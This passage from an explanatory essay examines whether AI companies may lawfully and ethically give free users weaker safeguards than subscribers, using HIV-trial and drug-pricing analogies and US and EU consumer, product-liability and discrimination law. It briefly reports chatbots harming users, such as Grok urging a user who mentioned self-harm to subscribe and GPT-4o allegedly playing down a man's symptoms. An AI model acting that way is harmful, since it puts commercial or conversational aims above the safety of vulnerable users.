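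Benjamin Ferguson adds that someone exploits another person only if they believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong that person. OpenAI publishes scores for its free and paid models, so it can't claim to be unaware of the gap between them, though it may think the gap is fair.

The case for calling an ordinary free plan exploitative therefore seems weak. It would be much stronger if the company hid the difference between its free and paid versions, or made the free version less safe in order to push people into paying. That is why it looked bad when Grok told Hart, who had just mentioned self-harm, to subscribe for more use.

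### A slightly safer free product

The non-worseness claim compares the free plan with nothing, but companies usually have other options. Suppose a free user brings in 50 cents a month and costs 40 cents to serve. If the company had to use the large model, serving each user would cost $2. It would lose $1.50 per user and might well close the plan. An extra filter would cost 1 cent and leave a profit of 9 cents, so free users would keep the service if the company had to add one.

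Some real safeguards are about this cheap, such as the short ethical instruction that prevented most of the harmful actions in the *Lumen-bench* tests.

Whether a government should force companies to add such safeguards depends partly on the companies' profits. The Stanford entry explains that banning a bad deal can lead a seller with a lot of market power to offer a better one, while a seller in a highly competitive market may have nothing better to offer. A rich AI company could absorb the extra cent, but a charity running a health chatbot at a loss might have to shut it down.

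Deciding how much to spend on safeguards is also hard, since a little more money might add another filter. A sensible limit is the point where the same money would prevent more harm by keeping the service open to more people.

### The HIV trials of the 1990s

In 1997, doctors argued bitterly about whether "better than nothing" is good enough. An American trial had shown in 1994 that the drug AZT cut HIV transmission from mothers to babies by two-thirds. But women had to start taking it as early as the 14th week of pregnancy, and it cost about $800, according to The New York Review of Books. Poor countries couldn't afford that, and many women there didn't see a doctor until late in pregnancy. Researchers therefore tested shorter, cheaper treatments in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In most of these trials, some women got a placebo.

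Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American campaign group Public Citizen, objected that babies would die of HIV infections that the researchers could have prevented. Public Citizen's *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials* called it a double standard that both US-funded studies in the United States gave every woman an effective drug, while only one of the 16 studies in developing countries gave AZT to every group.

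Angell made the same charge in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine. She compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers observed 412 poor Black men with syphilis for decades and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. In both cases, she wrote, the excuse was that the subjects wouldn't have got treatment anyway. International guidelines required the "best" proven treatment for everyone in a trial, and she warned that changing "best" to "local" could lead to widespread exploitation. She also thought informed consent wasn't enough protection, because researchers have so much more knowledge and authority than their subjects.

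In *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997), Varmus and Satcher, who headed the two US agencies that sponsored the trials, called the comparison with Tuskegee unfair. They argued that nobody had shown the long treatment to work in these countries, which couldn't afford it anyway, and that a placebo group would give a definite answer about the short one. *It is not just about “the trial”* records another argument for placebos: if researchers had compared the short treatment with the long one, they might have rejected the short one as less effective, even if it was much better than nothing.

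The first result, in February 1998, showed that a $50 course of AZT cut HIV transmission by 40% to 50%. This didn't end the dispute, because the critics had objected to how the researchers got the answer. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Issues in International Research* notes that another trial in Thailand, run at the same time, compared the new treatment with the standard one, which showed that researchers could run a trial without a placebo group.

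The commission also lists the defence that the trials left the women no worse off, which is very close to the non-worseness claim. Free chatbot users are in a better position than the women who got a placebo, since they get something useful. But AI companies can't use the defenders' best argument, that the placebo groups helped researchers find a treatment more countries could afford, because no discovery depends on giving free users a weaker chatbot.

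### Cheaper drugs for more people

A later dispute, about treatment instead of research, is a closer parallel. *The ethics of expanding access to cheaper, less effective treatments* (Persad and Emanuel, 2016) compares two HIV drugs. Stavudine-based treatment cost about $60 per person a year but could cause nerve damage and other serious side effects. Tenofovir-based treatment was safer but cost about $150. Moving 15 million people from stavudine to tenofovir would have cost an extra $1.35 billion a year. The same money would have bought stavudine-based treatment for 22.5 million people, more than the roughly 20 million people with HIV who had no treatment.

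Persad and Emanuel argue that the cheaper drug does more good per dollar and helps the worst-off, the people with no treatment. They also think it promotes equality, because the gap between treated and untreated patients is much bigger than the gap between patients on different drugs. But they accept that an expensive drug is sometimes better value, and that extending treatment from 90% of patients to all of them can be very costly.

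In a second paper, *The Case for Resource Sensitivity* (2017), they explain when different standards are acceptable. A poor country may use a cheaper treatment because the money saved could do more good elsewhere in its health system, but never because its people matter less. They also mention, but don't adopt, a minimum quality that every treatment must meet.

They conclude that different standards can be reasonable within a country as well as between countries. But they add that solidarity is a stronger argument for a single standard among fellow citizens, so it is also reasonable to insist on one at home while accepting different standards abroad. If they are right about solidarity, a gap between free and paying users in London may be harder to defend than a gap between users in London and users in Kano.

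Critics of Persad and Emanuel doubt that the choice is so stark. The doctor Paul Farmer argued that health projects should aim for the highest standards everywhere, and that a focus on cost often conflicts with social justice. Others argued that demanding the best drugs would lower their prices. Persad and Emanuel reply that this might work, but that sellers might also offer poor patients nothing. People who would gladly have taken the older drug would then suffer because of a bargaining strategy they never agreed to.

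In *Urgently Creating the Better in Global Health*, Marlink (2017) agrees that cheaper treatment is sometimes right but warns that early success can lead to complacency, so that "the good may become the enemy of the better". Persad and Emanuel's example of bacterial meningitis supports both sides. In 1997 the World Health Organization recommended a cheap combination of drugs with serious side effects for developing countries and a safer drug, ceftriaxone, for developed ones. It did not recommend ceftriaxone for developing countries until 2005, after a cheap generic version became available.

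ChatGPT subscribers got a better health model in July 2026, and free users got one only weeks later. The free model still scored lower than the subscribers' model, and OpenAI has no obligation to keep narrowing the gap.

### What carries over to chatbots

Each patient who switched to tenofovir cost about $90 more a year to treat. A larger AI model also adds to the cost of every answer, so Persad and Emanuel's argument applies to it quite well. The argument hardly applies to safeguards that a company has already built. Once a company has trained a refusal into a model, extending it to another million users of that model costs almost nothing. The argument partly applies to a guard model, which has to process every message and so adds some cost to each one.

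The argument also depends on who chooses the weaker product and where the savings go. A health ministry that buys a cheaper drug can spend the difference on malaria. When the US Senate debated drug exports in 1986, Ted Kennedy said it would be arrogant for Americans to deny people abroad a medicine just because its risks would be unacceptable in the United States. But OpenAI, not a Nigerian ministry, chose the model that free users in Kano get, and OpenAI decides how to spend the savings. The case for tiers is strong if the savings pay for free access for more people, but if they only increase profits, the company can't defend the weaker model by pointing to the good that the money does elsewhere.

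Patients on a cheaper drug often have a doctor who can explain the side effects, watch for symptoms and sometimes switch them to a safer drug. Most free chatbot users have nobody doing this, so it is more important that the company tells them the free product has weaker safeguards than the paid one.

A poor clinic may have no tenofovir to give, but OpenAI already runs both models and could move one free user to the better one in seconds, even if it couldn't afford to move everyone. So cost is a good reason not to give free users the better model all the time, but a weak reason to withhold it in an emergency.

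Persad and Emanuel note that two arguments from the research dispute, about exploitation and about researchers' special duties to trial participants, don't apply to ordinary medical care. Free users are mostly like patients in this respect, but they are also slightly like research participants, because OpenAI learns from their conversations unless they opt out. That seems to give OpenAI a little more responsibility for them than a charity has for the people it helps.

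### Paying for capability and paying for protection

A natural compromise is to let companies charge for capability, such as better code or faster images, but not for protection, such as crisis helplines or a filter against self-harm instructions, just as a car maker may charge extra for a bigger engine but not for seat belts. It is attractive because protection is often cheap to extend, and because people's need for it doesn't depend on what they can pay. ChatGPT roughly fitted this pattern in August 2026, when its free and paid models scored almost the same on self-harm.

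Capability and protection are much harder to separate for advice. A model that reasons better is more likely to identify a dangerous combination of medicines, and one with a longer memory is less likely to lose track of an allergy. The health tests OpenAI uses also combine the two, assessing accuracy, completeness and communication along with safety and whether the model tells people to get help. The ten-point gap between the free and paid models on the professional health test could therefore come mostly from differences in useful detail or mostly from differences in safety.

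One solution is to let the company charge for an improvement if answers without it would only be less useful, but not if they could seriously hurt someone, in which case the improvement counts as protection. Telling a tuberculosis patient to keep taking the pills is protection, so the free product should do it. The company could charge for summarising the latest research on shorter treatments, which is extra capability.

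A weaker model that can't answer a risky question reliably can sometimes still protect people by flagging the risk and its own uncertainty. That is little help to someone who has no doctor and needs the answer. The company could instead send risky questions to the better model, whatever plan the user is on. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when ChatGPT began moving emotional conversations to a more cautious model.

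The cost of giving free users a better model for risky questions would depend on how many questions count as risky. If the better model costs ten times as much per answer, using it for 1% of free conversations would raise the cost of answering free users by 9%. Using it for 20% would nearly triple the cost. Health questions are so common that a company would probably have to reserve the better model for the most dangerous cases, such as urgent symptoms and decisions about stopping a medicine.

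## Can a company lawfully give some customers weaker safeguards?

A company can generally give some customers weaker safeguards than others. Consumer law in the United States and the European Union mostly sets minimum standards, so a safety gap between free and paying users is not unlawful in itself. A company breaks the law if it offers a version that falls below those standards or misleads customers about what they are getting.

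Lawmakers and judges designed most of these minimums for things people buy, so it is unsettled how far they apply to a free chatbot. Suppose Dana, who takes a blood thinner, asks the free version of a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. It tells her a few days will be fine, and she ends up in hospital with a serious stomach bleed. The paid version would have told her not to take ibuprofen without asking a doctor.

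### Unfair practices

The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In 1980 the FTC, which enforces the Act, told Congress how it decides whether a practice is unfair, and Congress later wrote that test into the Act. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

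Dana's injury is clearly substantial. The FTC counts unwarranted health risks as well as financial losses, and it can act on a small harm if many people suffer it. The danger also extends beyond rare cases. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, cites a Mount Sinai evaluation in which ChatGPT's health feature underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

It is less clear whether Dana could have avoided the injury. She could have asked a pharmacist or paid for a subscription. The FTC normally trusts people to compare products, but it makes an exception when a seller hinders them, for example by withholding important information about performance. OpenAI publishes safety scores for its free and paid models, but in technical reports that few users read. The FTC also accepts that some precautions, such as hiring experts to test every product, cost too much to expect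 of ordinary people. Dana's argument would be much weaker if the app had told her to check with a pharmacist.

The case would probably depend on how the FTC weighs the practice's benefits against its harms. The FTC also counts the harm a remedy could do, such as weakening incentives to innovate. The result depends heavily on how the FTC describes the practice. If it is "giving free users a smaller model", the company can point to the millions of people who get useful answers for free. If it is "leaving out a drug warning that costs a fraction of a cent", the benefits are tiny.

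Dana couldn't bring this claim herself because only the FTC can enforce the Act, though many states have similar laws that let individuals sue. The FTC's present chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also taken a narrow view of unfairness in an AI case. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson opposed penalising a company in 2024 whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He insisted on proof of substantial, unavoidable injury and objected to blaming a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. That objection is weaker in Dana's case, where the chatbot's own answer caused the harm.

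### Misleading safety claims

Deception is often easier to prove than unfairness because a practice's benefits don't count in its defence (Spencer Fane, *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*). To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Implied claims and half-truths can also be deceptive under this test.

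Suppose the company had advertised that its health answers were better than doctors' answers, when only the paid model's were. Free users could reasonably have thought the claim applied to their model too, and Dana might have asked a pharmacist if she had known it didn't. But it is much harder to accuse a company of deception when it openly tells people that subscribers get a stronger health model, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

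The FTC may go further. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which AI companies' marketing implicitly promises that they aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". A company could break that promise by secretly steering answers towards some other goal. The FTC has ideological goals in mind, but its wording might also cover a company that deliberately made its free model worse at health questions to sell subscriptions, since users wouldn't expect that either.

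The FTC's proposal would probably not help Dana. A free plan with a smaller model looks like a response to limited resources. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would not treat ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits as deceptive. The FTC could still act against a company that misstated how often such mistakes happen. A warning buried in the terms of service might not protect the company if its marketing gave the opposite impression.

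Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the idea of an implied promise goes beyond the FTC's established policy on deception, though he supports the exception for mistakes caused by technical limits. The exception seems necessary, since without it every wrong answer could become evidence of fraud.

State governments are already using ordinary rules against false claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and failures to discourage suicide. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another under Texas consumer law. These suits mainly allege that OpenAI misled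 the public about safety, which doesn't depend on free users getting a worse product than subscribers.

### Is the paid version proof of a safer design?

Product liability is more useful to an injured person because it can lead to compensation. In most American states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, so the victim doesn't have to prove the company was careless. A product can be defective because of its design, even if the factory made it exactly as planned.

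Many courts require the victim to show that there was a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger. New York's courts weigh several factors, which DiFiore lists in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.*, a 2019 judgment of the state's highest court. They include how useful and how dangerous the product is, whether a safer design was available, whether the safer product would still work and be reasonably priced, whether the victim could have known of the danger or avoided it, and whether the maker could spread the extra cost.

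The company's paid chatbot would be strong evidence on some of these points. It would show that a safer design exists and works for millions of people, so the company could hardly call it impractical. The company's tests would also show that it knew about the difference in safety.

But the paid chatbot doesn't prove that the company could reasonably have given everyone the same model. If running the large model for free users cost far more than they bring in, a jury could decide that the safer design was unreasonably expensive. Dana would do better to point to a smaller change, such as an automatic warning about drug interactions or a rule that sends questions about blood thinners to the better model. The paid version would then serve mainly to show that the company knew how to answer such questions correctly.

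Courts have also accepted that a company may sell products with different levels of protection. In 1990 a federal appeals court heard a case about a Missouri state trooper who was killed by a shot to the side while wearing a bulletproof vest that covered only his front and back. Vests with more coverage were on sale. The court overturned an award against the vest's maker, reasoning that if companies could sell only the safest version of a product, nobody could sell convertibles or small cars.

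That reasoning would help an AI company, but a court that cares about what buyers can see for themselves might reasonably treat Dana's case differently. Anyone who put on the vest could see that it left their sides exposed, whereas Dana couldn't tell that the free model was unreliable on drug interactions, because its answer about ibuprofen sounded as confident as its answers about anything else.

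The law is more favorable to plaintiffs in California, where most of the ChatGPT suits are pending. A plaintiff there can prove that a design is defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The company would then have to explain why the free chatbot lacked a safeguard that the paid one had.

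### Proving that the paid model would have helped

Dana also has to show that the safer design would probably have prevented her injury. This is assumed in the invented case, but real claimants would find it hard to prove.

OpenAI's free model gave 38 faulty answers to difficult medical, legal and financial questions for every 32 from the paid one, according to the company's August 2026 figures. If the paid model mostly goes wrong on the same questions, only about 6 of those 38, or 16%, would have been right on the paid plan. An average like this wouldn't be enough for a claimant who has to show that the paid model would *more likely than not* have given a safe answer.

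A better method is to send the claimant's own question to both models many times, since their answers vary. If the paid model warned against ibuprofen in 95 of 100 attempts and the free one in 40, Dana would have good evidence. But the company may have withdrawn both models by the time of a trial, so nobody outside it could run the test.

The company could also argue that the user caused the mistake by leaving something out. In an Oxford study of more than 1,200 participants, described by ArentFox Schiff, chatbots made the right diagnosis 94% of the time when researchers supplied the full clinical details, but people using them chose the right course of action less than half the time, partly because they left out symptoms. The argument isn't conclusive, because a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, and one that never asks about other medicines may be defective for that reason.

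### Optional safety equipment

A company might reply that Dana could have had the safer version and chose not to pay for it. The New York Court of Appeals set out a rule for roughly this situation in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999).

A school bus reversed into a driver who worked for the same bus company. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm, but the company had declined it because the noise might annoy the neighbours, and told its drivers to sound the horn instead. The injured driver argued that the alarm should have been standard. The court found the manufacturer not liable and set three conditions for the defence that a buyer declined an optional safety device, which DiFiore quotes in full. These conditions fit a bus company much better than someone like Dana.

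| Condition | The bus company | Dana | A business building an app on an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows the safety feature is available | Yes, it ran 190 school buses | Probably not | Often |
| The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature in some normal uses | Yes | Yes, for recipes or essays | Yes, for many apps |
| The buyer can weigh the benefits and risks of going without it, given how they will use the product | Yes, it compared the alarm's noise with using the horn | Hardly, as she can't judge how often the model is wrong about medicines | Often, if it tests the model |

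Dana may know that a paid plan exists without knowing that it includes better protection. She would learn little about drug interactions from a page that advertises faster answers and more images. The company would have a better defence if it had clearly explained the difference in safety, though even then she might not have been able to judge her own risk.

The reason for the New York rule also doesn't fit Dana's case. According to Wilson Elser's *Optional Safety Features Let the Sophisticated Purchaser Decide* (2014), courts leave the choice to well-informed buyers because some safety features have drawbacks and can increase the danger in certain settings. A strict chatbot filter may refuse harmless questions, so a hospital might sensibly want to turn it off. But a correct answer about blood thinners has no drawback for Dana, and the only reason to go without it is the price.

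If the conditions aren't met, the company loses this defence, but Dana would still have to prove that the free chatbot was defective. This is a New York rule, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

The *Scarangella* rule could matter more to people who use another company's app. In *Fasolas*, a man rented a small loader with an open cab, and a tree came through the opening and killed him. The rental firm had bought the loader without an optional door kit that cost $800 to $1,000. The lower courts refused to apply the rule because inexperienced customers would use the machine. The state's highest court disagreed, because a rental firm may know its customers and control what they use a machine for, and it ordered a new trial of the claim against the manufacturer and its distributor.

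Suppose a start-up builds a free health app on a cheap AI model and turns down the developer's optional medical filter. If the app then gives someone dangerous advice, the developer could argue that the start-up was an informed buyer that chose to go without the filter. The injured person would still have a claim against the start-up, but the start-up might have little money to pay it.

### Is a chatbot a product at all?

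All of this assumes that a chatbot counts as a product. American product liability law has traditionally covered physical goods, not services or ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. Dana's case looks uncomfortably similar because she was also hurt by wrong information.

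The leading decision on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit filed by a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. The company argued that software isn't a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claim go ahead. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the judge treated the app as a product as long as the alleged defect lay in its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this as part of a wider shift by courts toward examining how a digital product works instead of whether it is software.

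The decision is encouraging for victims, but a trial court made it early in the case, and it doesn't bind judges in other states. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026.

Dana would have to describe her complaint as one about design. She could argue that the company built a chatbot that answers questions about medicines without checking for interactions, or that it sent a dangerous question to its weaker model. The company would reply that her complaint is about the content of one answer. Both descriptions are accurate, which makes the distinction between design and content hard to apply to a program designed to produce content.

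She could avoid the problem by suing for negligence, which doesn't require a product. She would then have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and she could again use its paid version as evidence of what it knew. A March 2026 jury verdict in California makes this route look more promising. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users.

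### The cases against OpenAI

Lawsuits in California may provide clearer answers. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California brought together suits over GPT-4o from several counties as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The court found that the suits raise common questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent some of the plaintiffs. The group filed four more suits in October, and Bernard and Hendrix report that it expects these to join the others.

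Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the family of a student who died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about drugs has sued OpenAI for defective design, failure to warn and practising medicine without a licence. Other claims involve a man who killed his mother and then himself. A court refused to stop one of these claims, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

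Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, filed the suit closest to Dana's case in San Francisco in July 2026. He had used GPT-4o for advice about chronic health problems since June 2024. The complaint alleges that the chatbot diagnosed a nervous-system disorder, told him to stay in a recliner and repeatedly played down his symptoms. Hours before he collapsed, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and the chatbot replied that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". He had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, which his doctors blamed on prolonged immobility.

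Winters wants compensation, an end to GPT-4o and a halt to ChatGPT's health feature until independent auditors check it. OpenAI launched that feature the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A company spokesman replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that blaming a chatbot for someone's medical decisions oversimplifies what happened.

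That defence is partly persuasive, because Winters made a series of choices over many months. His claim that the chatbot's warnings became less frequent as he kept using it weakens the defence. A general disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with a feature that invites people to connect their medical records.

Winters argues that GPT-4o was too dangerous for anyone to use for medical advice, so his suit doesn't depend on the feature giving free users a weaker model. If he wins, the result would be closer to a minimum safety standard than to equal safety for all users, since OpenAI could still make the paid version safer.

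### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union has settled some of the questions that American courts are still working out. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It covers products that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business, so it seems to cover a free chatbot funded by adverts. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

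If Dana lived in Lisbon, she would have to show that the chatbot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it and what its intended users need. The company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

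Timing could defeat her claim. The directive, which each member state has to implement through its own laws, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. OpenAI gave free users GPT-6 Luna in October, so it could argue that this model falls under the old rules from 1985, which never made clear whether they covered software. A substantial later change to the product could bring it under the new rules, but nobody yet knows how large a change to a chatbot would have to be.

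Under the directive, a product isn't defective *solely* because a better one is available or later becomes available. This protects companies that improve their products, but it also means Dana couldn't prove the free model defective just by showing that the paid one is safer. She could still use the comparison alongside other evidence, such as adverts that encouraged people to ask about their medicines.

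The paid version might help her more in rebutting one of the company's defences. In most member states, a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company would struggle to argue this about a mistake that its own paid model already avoided.

The mushroom problem has also come up in Europe. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by covering the skin with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a painful skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was separate from the printed paper. The new directive keeps this distinction by stating in its preamble that information is not a product.

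An AI company would probably argue that its chatbot's answers are only information. Dana could reply that a newspaper still works as a newspaper when one of its articles is wrong, but a chatbot's main function is to generate answers, so a tendency to generate dangerous ones is a fault in the software itself. Her argument seems stronger. If courts rejected it, the directive would do little about the most common way a chatbot can injure someone, even though AI systems are explicitly products under it. But the Court of Justice hasn't decided the question.

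She would also get help with evidence. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material, which might include its test results for both models. Disclosure would make it easier to find out what the paid model would have answered. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

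### Paying with personal data

Another EU law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, gives consumers rights when a digital service does not meet the required standard. It applies when people pay, or when they provide personal data that the company uses for more than running the service or meeting its legal duties. By default, OpenAI trains its models on free users' conversations, so free users in the EU are probably covered.

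The directive requires the service to match its description and to have the qualities that are normal for services of the same type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. Dana's company would argue that its chatbot should be compared with other free chatbots, which also make mistakes. Dana might reply that free and paid chatbots are the same type of service, and that the company's public statements led her to expect reliable answers about health. The directive doesn't settle how much a free user can expect.

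A company can offer a service below the normal standard if it tells the consumer exactly how the service falls short and the consumer separately and expressly agrees. This requires much more than scrolling past a disclaimer. A free chatbot, for example, might show a message saying that the free model is less reliable on medicines, with a box to tick. Few people would read the message carefully, though Dana might have.

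The remedies are weak for someone in her position. She can ask the company to fix the service, and she can end the contract if it doesn't. She can't get a price reduction because she paid nothing. Whether she can claim compensation for her injury depends on each member state's law. The directive gives free users a right to a decent service, but someone who has already been hurt would do better to rely on product liability.

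### Vulnerable consumers and products that only look the same

EU rules on unfair commercial practices give some extra protection to vulnerable people. Courts normally judge a practice by how it would affect an average consumer. But if the company could foresee that the practice would distort the decisions only of a group who are especially vulnerable because of age, illness or credulity, courts judge it by how it would affect an average member of that group.

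Suppose an advert encourages people with chronic illnesses to ask the free chatbot about their treatment and leaves out the paid model's much better results. A healthy adult might take it as ordinary boasting, but someone who is ill and can't get a doctor's appointment might rely on it. If Dana had seen such an advert, this rule would help her show that it was misleading. The rule wouldn't help if she had only asked a question and got a bad answer, because it covers how a company influences customers' choices, not the quality of its product.

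The same rules ban some kinds of *dual quality*, which means selling different goods that look the same. People in central and eastern Europe had complained for years that well-known brands sold them worse food than they sold in the west. The European Commission's researchers compared 128 food products across 19 countries and reported in 2019 that 9% had different ingredients in identical packaging, and another 22% had different ingredients in similar packaging. They found no consistent division between east and west.

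Since 2022, marketing a good in one EU member state as identical to a good sold in others can be misleading if their composition or characteristics differ significantly. The company has a defence if legitimate and objective factors justify the difference. The answer also depends on whether the practice would affect an average consumer's decision to buy.

This rule wouldn't help Dana, because the free and paid plans are openly different and both are available in her country. The rule fits gaps between languages better. If a company sells the same subscription in Dublin and Riga, under the same name and at the same price, but its safeguards work much less well in Latvian, a Latvian customer could complain that the product only looks the same. The company might answer that there is far less Latvian text to train on, which would be a legitimate reason for some of the difference but not for leaving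 out safeguards it could easily have added.

The rule probably doesn't cover chatbots, though. It refers to "a good", while the wider rules apply to any "product", which includes digital services and digital content. The 2019 law added both the dual-quality rule and the digital items in the definition of a product, so its drafters had digital services in mind when they chose the narrower word.

A Latvian customer could rely instead on the general ban on misleading people about a product's main characteristics, which does cover digital services. The company could comply with that ban by telling customers in Latvia that its safeguards are weaker in Latvian, without strengthening them. Whether the gap is also unlawful discrimination is a separate question.

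## Is it unlawful discrimination to protect some language groups less well?

In the United States, protecting some language groups less well usually isn't unlawful discrimination unless someone meant to treat the group worse. In the European Union, it can be unlawful even without that intent, if the language group is largely an ethnic group and there is no good reason for the gap. American and European discrimination laws generally protect only people within their own territory, so they don't help the tuberculosis patient in Kano.

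Suppose a county health agency in San Diego runs a chatbot for residents. Hodan, who grew up in Somalia, asks it in Somali how much fever medicine to give her baby, and it gives the dose for an older child. Testers later ask the chatbot the same 500 questions in English and in Somali. They find 5 harmful answers in English and 20 in Somali, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

### Same treatment, different effects

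*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a characteristic that the law protects, such as race or religion. The agency would be doing this if it deliberately turned off the dosage checks for Somalis. *Indirect discrimination*, which American lawyers call *disparate impact*, means using a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. Hodan's complaint is about indirect discrimination, because the agency runs one model and one filter for everybody, and they happen to work badly in Somali.

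Her other difficulty is that few discrimination laws mention language. People can learn a new language, and no agency can operate in every language. American courts have mostly refused to treat language as equivalent to national origin. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memo from Attorney General Pamela Bondi, lists failed claims by Spanish speakers who got social security forms only in English and by Hmong-speaking crime victims who got no interpreter from the police.

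A claimant can still try to show that language is a proxy for national or ethnic origin. This is easier for Somali than for Spanish, because nearly all native speakers of Somali are ethnically Somali. A dialect can also be a proxy for race. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2019 study in which automatic classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A chatbot filter with that fault could disadvantage Black users even though they write in English, the language with the most safety data.

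Some human rights treaties do list language. The European Convention on Human Rights names both language and property, but it binds governments, not companies.

Income is seldom a protected ground, so giving people a worse model because they can't pay is rarely discrimination in law. In 1991 the California Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a landlord's rule that tenants must earn at least three times the rent. France is an exception because it banned discrimination based on economic vulnerability in 2016. Even there, a company could argue that it charges everyone the same price and doesn't know who is poor.

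### From *Lau* to *Sandoval*

Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal financial assistance. It covers Hodan's agency if the agency gets federal grants. It rarely covers an AI company, because selling a chatbot to the government at a normal price doesn't count as receiving assistance.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) involved about 1,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry in San Francisco who spoke no English and got no extra help to learn it. The Court held that the same textbooks and teachers weren't equal treatment for children who couldn't understand them, but it didn't choose a remedy itself. It disagreed with a lower court, which had reasoned that the schools weren't responsible for the disadvantages children arrived with.

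An agency that gives everyone the same chatbot makes much the same mistake if the chatbot works badly in Somali. But California required the pupils to attend school and to master English before they could graduate, while nobody has to use a chatbot. The comparison would be closer if the agency had closed its telephone advice line, because people would then have less choice about using the chatbot.

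*Lau* lost much of its force after the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001. Alabama had made English its official language and offered its driving test only in English. Martha Sandoval sued under federal regulations that banned practices with discriminatory effects. The court ruled that individuals couldn't enforce those regulations, because Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination. It assumed the regulations were valid and didn't decide whether the English-only test was discriminatory.

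After *Sandoval*, someone like Hodan couldn't sue under Title VI over an unintended gap, but she could complain to the federal department that funded the agency. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* lists the four factors that government guidance used: how many people with limited English a programme served, how often they used it, how important the service was and what resources were available. Advice on a baby's medicine is clearly important, so an agency with many Somali-speaking users would have had a weak excuse for doing nothing.

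### The federal retreat

That route has largely closed. In March 2025 President Trump made English the country's official language and revoked a 2000 order that had required agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In April he ordered the government to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. That December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations.

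The U.S. Department of Justice argued in *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) that Congress had banned only intentional discrimination. It also argued that liability for unintended effects pushes organisations to consider race to balance outcomes. The first argument has strong support in *Sandoval*. The second doesn't fit a chatbot well, because the agency could test and improve its Somali answers without sorting anyone by race.

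The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in June, and the U.S. Department of Education (2026) announced the same change in July. The health department's change took effect on 24 July. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) concludes that people with disparate-impact claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI", though other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognise these claims.

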